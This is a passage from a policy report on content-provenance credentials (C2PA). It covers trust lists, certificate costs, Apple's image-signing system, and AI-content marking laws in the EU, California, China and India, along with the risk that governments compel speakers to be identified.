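But the government had not published the full report by early May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Missed Opportunity on Tanzania Election Violence* (2026). Without a list of which items the commission rejected and why, outsiders can't check its judgments. If AI had been used to alter 10% of its 1,330 items, for example, people could use the statement that some images were manipulated to dismiss any of the other 1,197.

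If a witness in Dar es Salaam had signed a video with their name to rebut claims that it was fabricated, they would have given the police evidence for a prosecution. CIR's checks didn't require a signature, so it could publish its conclusions without naming anyone who filmed.

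## Setting the rules: trust lists and legal mandates

Anyone who accepts a signed picture relies on whoever put the signer on a trust list, just as anyone who accepts CIR's findings about Tanzania relies on CIR's judgment. C2PA keeps the most important of these lists. Legislators in Europe, California and Asia now require companies to mark files in similar ways.

### Who runs C2PA

C2PA began in February 2021, when founders of two earlier projects joined forces. Adobe backed one, and the BBC and Microsoft backed the other. Members now include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Sony. A place on the steering committee costs $27,000, and only members at that tier can approve a final version of the standard, according to the World Privacy Forum. The one-person news site in the earlier example would have to spend 90% of its $30,000 income to get a vote.

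WITNESS has had more influence than most nonprofits because it joined at the start. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) describes how WITNESS helped write guiding principles that mention privacy and possible misuse. Because the companies had already accepted these principles, WITNESS could cite them in later technical arguments without debating them again. WITNESS also pushed for a task force on threats and harms, which it co-chairs. Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, who both work for WITNESS, credit its influence to early arrival, specialist knowledge and some money, and they think few other groups could repeat it.

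C2PA has also submitted its standard to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. By June 2025 the text was a committee draft, an early version that those bodies comment on before voting on a final one. Legislators often write international standards into law, so ISO approval would make the standard easier for them to adopt. It would also give national bodies a say in later versions, and some of them answer to governments that want to know who is speaking.

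### Getting onto the list

C2PA's January 2024 specification introduced an official trust list, but C2PA (2025) acknowledges that for more than a year it kept an unofficial one internally. In June 2025, C2PA opened a conformance program, which checks products and certificate authorities before listing them. Any certificate authority that meets the published policy can now apply.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* page describes how the maker of a camera app or editing tool can get a signing certificate. The maker fills in a form, signs a legal agreement with C2PA and documents the product's security, including how the product creates and stores its keys and what stops people from abusing the product. Program staff review the evidence and ask questions. If they accept the product, it joins a public list, and an approved certificate authority can issue the certificate.

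C2PA planned four security levels and launched with two, according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025). It also planned to start asking for independent confirmation of what applicants report about their own systems.

Replacing a trust list can affect photos people have already taken. C2PA froze its old list on January 1, 2026, and promises that pictures signed with a certificate from that list while it was valid will always count as valid under the old rules. But checking software no longer has to recognize the old list, according to *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, a product page from the certificate company SSL.com. A genuine photo from 2025 may therefore look trusted in one tool and unrecognized in another.

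The price of a certificate has fallen. Since June 2026, SSL.com has given a free one-year certificate to products that have passed the program. In *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, its chief executive, Grove, argued that if certificates cost as much as corporate contracts, only corporations could fully take part. The argument seems right, though SSL.com sells certificates and gains if more products need them.

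The free offer's limits matter for a camera app. SSL.com's product page lists 2,500 timestamps a year, though Grove promises up to 10,000 in a post. At the lower limit, 500 people taking one photo a day would use up the year's timestamps in five days, and their later photos may stop verifying when the certificate expires.

The free offer also covers only one certificate, at the lower security level. If the developers put its private key inside the app, anyone who takes the app apart can extract the key and sign fakes. If they keep the key on their own server, a witness needs an internet connection to sign, and the server receives at least a fingerprint of every picture. Giving each phone its own key avoids both problems, but SSL.com offers device certificates only to customers on its enterprise plan.

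### Counting the gatekeepers

The table shows who can stop each of two example organizations before its pictures appear as trusted. One is a three-person team that has built a camera app for human rights groups. The other is a small newsroom that uses other companies' cameras and software but wants viewers to see its own name.

| Gatekeeper | Camera app | Newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Phone maker | Runs the app store and may have to vouch for the phone | No direct role |
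| C2PA's conformance program | Reviews the app | Must have accepted the newsroom's tools |
| Certificate authority | Issues the app's certificate | Issues the newsroom's own certificate |
| IPTC | No role | Confirms the newsroom's identity |
| Government register | No direct role | Lists the newsroom as a legal entity |
| Platform or checking software | Keeps and displays the credential | Keeps and displays the credential |

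The app has to get past four gatekeepers, and the newsroom has to get past five. Each gatekeeper's requirements may be reasonable, but the combined burden may still be too high. If an honest newsroom has a 90% chance of satisfying each gatekeeper, and the decisions are independent, it has about a 59% chance of satisfying all five.

The newsroom can more easily publish pictures from a listed camera with the camera's credential intact. Then only the camera's maker needs C2PA's approval, and the newsroom depends only on the platform to display the result. But viewers see the camera company's name instead of the newsroom's, and the camera's certificate may link the pictures to each other.

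The app's developers have no such shortcut. Before version 2.0, a tool could sign on behalf of a person or organization without being on any list. C2PA acknowledges in its assessment of possible harms that the change "may add barriers" for small organizations that want to sign their work. It also expects signing not to work in pirated software, which many people use where they can't afford the legal version.

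### The harms assessment and its critics

The task force that WITNESS co-chairs wrote that assessment. It lists 38 possible harms in four groups: denial of important services, violations of human rights, damage to social and democratic institutions, and physical or emotional harm. WITNESS held consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok to inform it.

C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* rates each harm on five scales, and it rates the use of biometric and digital identity systems without public accountability as high on four and moderate on the other. Another entry concerns searches of the world's credentials by location. Such a search would resemble the geofence warrant in the Virginia robbery case, except that anyone with access to an index of credentials could run it without asking a judge. The assessment treats this as a significant concern because one of C2PA's intended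 uses is for journalists to run such searches.

C2PA responded mainly with guidance, recommending, for instance, that software get a creator's consent before collecting data. But Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory point out that the guidance is voluntary, and that a company could cite its existence as evidence that the company had dealt with the problem. They wrote in 2025 that it was too early to tell whether the recommendations would outweigh commercial pressure.

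WITNESS therefore proposed an independent body to examine products that follow the technical rules but harm people. It could recommend penalties, including revoking a product's certificate. Its members would come from different parts of the world and be independent of C2PA, the certificate authorities and the companies that make the products. The body was still an idea in June 2025, and it would be another gatekeeper, though one meant to protect users.

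The World Privacy Forum was more critical in its September 2025 report, which found that C2PA had not published its criteria for the trust list or the names of the people who applied them. Goldman (2025), in *Big Tech’s standard for fighting AI fakes puts privacy on the line*, wrote that people might dismiss the work of small outlets and independent journalists who didn't make the list. Kate Kaye, a co-author of the forum's report, told Goldman that "who is trusted and who isn't and who decides" was still an open question.

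Goldman's article includes no reply from C2PA. In an earlier interview with the World Privacy Forum, Leonard Rosenthol, an Adobe scientist who chairs C2PA's technical working group, said that C2PA measures trust in the signer and leaves viewers to judge the information. He also said that a credential can be "well-formed" or "valid" without being "trusted", partly so that unlisted signers don't look dishonest.

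The criticism that the criteria are secret is now weaker. The World Privacy Forum finished its research as the conformance program was opening and did not review the program. C2PA has since published its security requirements, certificate policy and lists. It is still fair to ask who decides, because C2PA leaves product vetting to an "Administering Authority", and publishing the criteria doesn't give a rejected applicant an independent appeal.

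The World Privacy Forum also objected that C2PA treats missing information as a bad sign. C2PA's harms assessment states that a picture is not untrustworthy merely because it lacks credentials. Both are partly right, because they describe different cases. A picture with no credential gets no verdict, but an example in C2PA's design guidance shows an unlisted signer's edit as "invalid", with a note that something unknown or untrusted happened. A small newsroom that signs with its own unlisted key could therefore look worse than one that never signs.

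A researcher who tested credentials on an election observation mission similarly worried that warnings about an "unknown" origin, which appeared because a certificate wasn't on the list, would confuse viewers and make them distrustful. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives designers a better rule, which is to treat a credential as evidence when it is present and as "silent when absent".

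### When one company keeps the list

Apple judges and signs every picture in its Reference Image system itself, so it has no list of outside signers. An independent app developer or a rival camera maker can't apply to have its pictures signed.

Apple's arrangement is easier to enter, though, for a photographer who can afford the phone. It requires no application or legal entity, and Apple doesn't attach a name. A pseudonymous reporter with an iPhone 18 Pro has to satisfy one gatekeeper, compared with five for a registered newsroom that wants its name in a Content Credential.

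The weakness appears when Apple makes a mistake. If owners submitted 10 million genuine pictures a year and Apple's fraud check wrongly rejected one in 10,000, it would reject 1,000 genuine pictures a year, and their owners couldn't examine the private AI model that rejected them. Gregory considers the secrecy defensible because publishing the model would help forgers. Apple can also revoke every image from a sensor whose pictures drift too far from what its sensors should produce. Damage from a fire or an explosion might conceivably cause such drift in an honest owner's phone.

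An owner who disputes Apple's decision to revoke a sensor may have little evidence. Once Apple has produced the viewable image, the phone moves the signed "digital negative" to its deleted photos and erases it after 30 days unless the owner recovers it. If Apple revokes the sensor six months later, an outside expert may have no original to examine.

Under C2PA, a developer rejected by one certificate authority can try another, but one rejected by the conformance program has no alternative. C2PA's paperwork mostly excludes small organizations. Apple's system excludes people who can't buy its phone, and photographers it wrongly rejects have no independent judge to appeal to.

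### What the marking laws require

Most marking laws apply to AI companies and people who publish fakes. They don't require a witness to sign a genuine photo. Truth Vouch (2026), a software vendor, counted three major jurisdictions that required labels on AI content by March: the EU, California and China. India also adopted rules in February.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*), with some extra time for generators already on the market. Companies that provide generators must put a machine-readable mark in synthetic images, sound, video and text, with exceptions such as tools that only assist with ordinary editing. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the disclosure can be less prominent in art and satire. Private individuals who make deepfakes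 for personal reasons don't have to disclose this. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this requires people to give their names. The closest it comes to rewarding them for doing so is an exception for AI-written text on matters of public interest. Publishers don't have to label such text if a human has reviewed it and a person or organization takes editorial responsibility. A registered newspaper can easily show that it meets these conditions, but a pseudonymous writer who takes responsibility may have to tell a regulator who they are to prove it.

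The European Commission published a final code of practice on marking and labeling on June 10, 2026, according to the Cyprus News Agency (2026). Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Drafts combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark because either can fail alone. Techdirt reports that WITNESS was apparently involved in the drafting, and attributes Anthropic's decision to watermark AI-written text to the EU rules.

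California's AI Transparency Act goes further because it also covers platforms and cameras. Its first part, which legislators postponed to August 2, 2026, applies to companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users. They must mark images, video and sound with hidden data giving the company, the system, the time and a unique identifier. They must also offer users a visible label and a free tool that detects their own marks. The tool must not reveal personal information it finds in a file.

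Under California law, from January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications, show users what they find, and stop knowingly stripping it. From January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in the state must build in a hidden mark that records the maker, the model and the time. The mark will be on by default, but owners can turn it off. The law doesn't name C2PA, but C2PA's standard is the obvious candidate.

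China's labeling rules took effect in September 2025. Generators must add visible labels and a hidden record identifying the provider and containing a reference number for the content, and platforms must check for the record. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then log who received it and keep that log for at least six months.

| Rule | What must carry a mark | Must it name the person? | Can the user switch it off? | Applies from |
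|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, generators | Synthetic images, sound, video and text | No | No | August 2026, later for existing tools |
| EU, professional users | Deepfakes and some AI-written text | No | No, with exceptions | August 2026 |
| California, generators | Synthetic images, video and sound | No | Only the visible label | August 2026 |
| California, platforms | Must keep and show existing provenance data | No | No | January 2027 |
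| California, cameras and phones | Photos, video and sound from new devices | No | Yes | January 2028 |
| China | AI-made text, images, sound and video | No, but the provider can trace the user | Only the visible label, with a log | September 2025 |
| India | Realistic synthetic images, video and sound | No | No | February 2026 |

Businesses outside these places have to pay attention to the new standards too. In September, Morris and Hamid were already advising South African companies on them in *The growing push for AI transparency* (2026).

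California's camera rule may do more than any other rule to make people expect signatures, although it lets owners turn signing off. In the earlier estimate, only 1% of genuine pictures now reach viewers with a signature. Suppose that some years after 2028, 60% of pictures come from devices that sign by default, owners leave signing on 90% of the time, and platforms preserve 90% of signatures. Then 49% of genuine pictures would arrive signed. If half of all pictures are fake, the chance that an unsigned one is fake would rise from 50.3% to 66%.

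The platform rule also removes an accidental privacy protection, because platforms that strip credentials have been deleting the names and serial numbers in them. California requires platforms to preserve only data that can't reasonably be tied to a particular user, so they may still remove personal details. But a credential is a signed package, and keeping all of it is easier than taking it apart. If a filmmaker forgets to turn off the setting that includes her name, many platforms that would have deleted it in 2026 will probably keep it in 2027.

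### Could a state demand names?

WITNESS argues that a government could turn this system into a register of speakers. In the central passage of its July 2026 report, as quoted by Techdirt, it imagines a law that makes journalists register their identity with a national authority before their work can carry verified credentials. Such a law, it writes, "would require no modification to the specifications whatsoever".

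The argument depends on how the standard handles identity. The design that preceded C2PA did not require linking a person to a file, according to WITNESS's *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020). A separate working group now maintains the identity assertion, which can draw on government documents such as driver's licenses. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told the World Privacy Forum that the assertion could probably also accept Estonia's state-issued digital identity.

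A government therefore only needs to make the optional entry compulsory and tell platforms to reject files without it. Checking software couldn't distinguish this from a legitimate use, such as a news agency requiring its own staff to sign. C2PA's harms assessment describes a similar danger, in which a state issues certificates to all its citizens and uses them to persecute journalists. Rosenthol told the World Privacy Forum that if someone wants to mandate how C2PA is used, "they can".

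WITNESS considers a well-meaning mistake more likely in the near future. A regulator might require C2PA credentials to fight fakes without knowing how they can expose a witness. Marks & Clerk, a law firm that helps companies follow the EU rules, said it had always assumed such rules were good until it heard WITNESS present the report. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* describes a related risk that policymakers will trust C2PA's signals more than its security justifies.

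The EU and California laws have so far avoided the obvious version of this mistake. Rosenthol advises governments to require provenance in general and leave out the details of C2PA, and both laws largely do this. Neither requires a speaker's name. California also defines personal provenance data separately from data about the system. Its definition of personal data includes device information that could reasonably be tied to a user, which should cover most serial numbers.

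But neither law would prevent a later one from requiring names. The EU's Article 50 allows other transparency duties in national law. If Greece carries out its plan to link social media accounts to real people, Article 50 wouldn't stop it from linking credentials to them too, though European data protection and human rights law might. California's camera rule specifies what a mark must contain, but a manufacturer that adds more could probably still comply. The main protection in both places is that legislators haven't required identification, and courts could object if they did.

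In China, the state can trace a file to a person even if the file doesn't contain a name. The hidden mark identifies the provider, which has already checked who its users are. An investigator with a reference number and access to the provider's records can find the person. A search for identity assertions in the marks would miss this link.

Compulsory credentials would make it easier for a government to identify people who post, even if real-name laws already let it identify most of them, as critics of WITNESS might object. A name in a file goes wherever the file goes, so the government wouldn't have to request it from a company that may be abroad and refuse to hand it over. A credential law is also easier to defend in public because it looks like a measure against fakes.

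C2PA could refuse to certify products that force people to identify themselves, or withdraw certificates already issued to them. This would put pressure on companies that want to sell abroad. But if a country's law required such products, its journalists could no longer sign pictures that the rest of the world trusts, even though they had no part in writing the law.

### Choices for a rule-writer

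A legislature, standards body or platform that wants the benefits of provenance can add several protections, but each has a drawback and some work against each other.

A ban on compulsory identity is probably the easiest rule to adopt, because few people have built anything that depends on compulsory identity. Adobe (2024) told American state legislators that identifying the creator should always be optional, so the industry could hardly object. The rule would forbid laws, platforms and software makers from requiring a name in a credential as a condition of publishing. It would need exceptions for employers and for buyers who commission work, and a platform might try to exploit those exceptions by calling its users contractors.

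A ban that covers only names would also be easy to get around. It should also cover serial numbers, certificates that link one picture to another, and records that let an issuer trace a certificate to its owner. This broader ban would weaken enforcement, because it would be harder to invalidate fakes already signed with a stolen key or to find out who made a signed fake.

Legislators could also forbid penalties for missing credentials, a "don't use" rule of the kind Peppet favored. It could stop a platform from hiding unsigned pictures, a court from excluding them, or an insurer from rejecting a claim only because a photo has no signature. It would also have to cover rewards, because moving signed pictures up a feed moves unsigned ones down.

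Such a rule means more fakes in circulation or more work to find them. In the scenario where 49% of genuine pictures arrive signed, suppose a platform receives 1,000 pictures, half of them fake. If it removed every unsigned picture, it would catch all 500 fakes, assuming forgers never sign, but lose 257 genuine pictures. Under the rule, it would have to check all 757 unsigned pictures by other means. A compromise would let platforms treat a missing credential as a reason to look more closely, but not as the only reason to remove or demote a picture.

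Opening the trust list means publishing the criteria, setting deadlines, explaining refusals and allowing appeals to someone outside C2PA. Public money could pay for small applicants' paperwork. Verification software could also let users add signers they trust, which would help a reporter known only by a cryptographic key.

A longer list is harder to protect, though. If each listed product has a 1% chance per year of having its key stolen, a list of 20 products has an 18% annual chance of at least one theft, and a list of 200 has an 87% chance. C2PA would need much better revocation, or certificates that last only a few days, to admit that many signers safely.

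A legislature could also require different companies to issue certificates and to run the platforms that show the pictures, or at least forbid a company from combining records from both jobs. Google makes the Pixel, issues its certificates and owns YouTube. It could in principle match a certificate to a phone and to an account, and it also decides how YouTube shows the result to viewers.

Full separation would be expensive. Google can afford to issue a new certificate for every photo because it earns money elsewhere, but an independent issuer would have to charge somebody. Separation would also add a gatekeeper and slow repairs. A ban on combining records keeps most of the benefit with smaller drawbacks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company obeys it.

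That makes outside audits important for the other rules too. Auditors could examine source code, which C2PA's program doesn't do, and check whether a product collects more data than its maker admits. They could also test Apple's fraud model without publishing it, by submitting genuine and fake pictures and reporting how often it gets each kind wrong. The test pictures should include some from old, scratched and overheated phones.

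Audits favor large companies unless somebody shares the cost. If an audit costs $50,000, a company that sells a million phones pays five cents per phone, while an app with 2,000 users pays $25 per user. A fee on each device sold could fund small developers' audits, but phone makers would be paying to help competitors onto the list, and they would probably want a say in how the auditors work.
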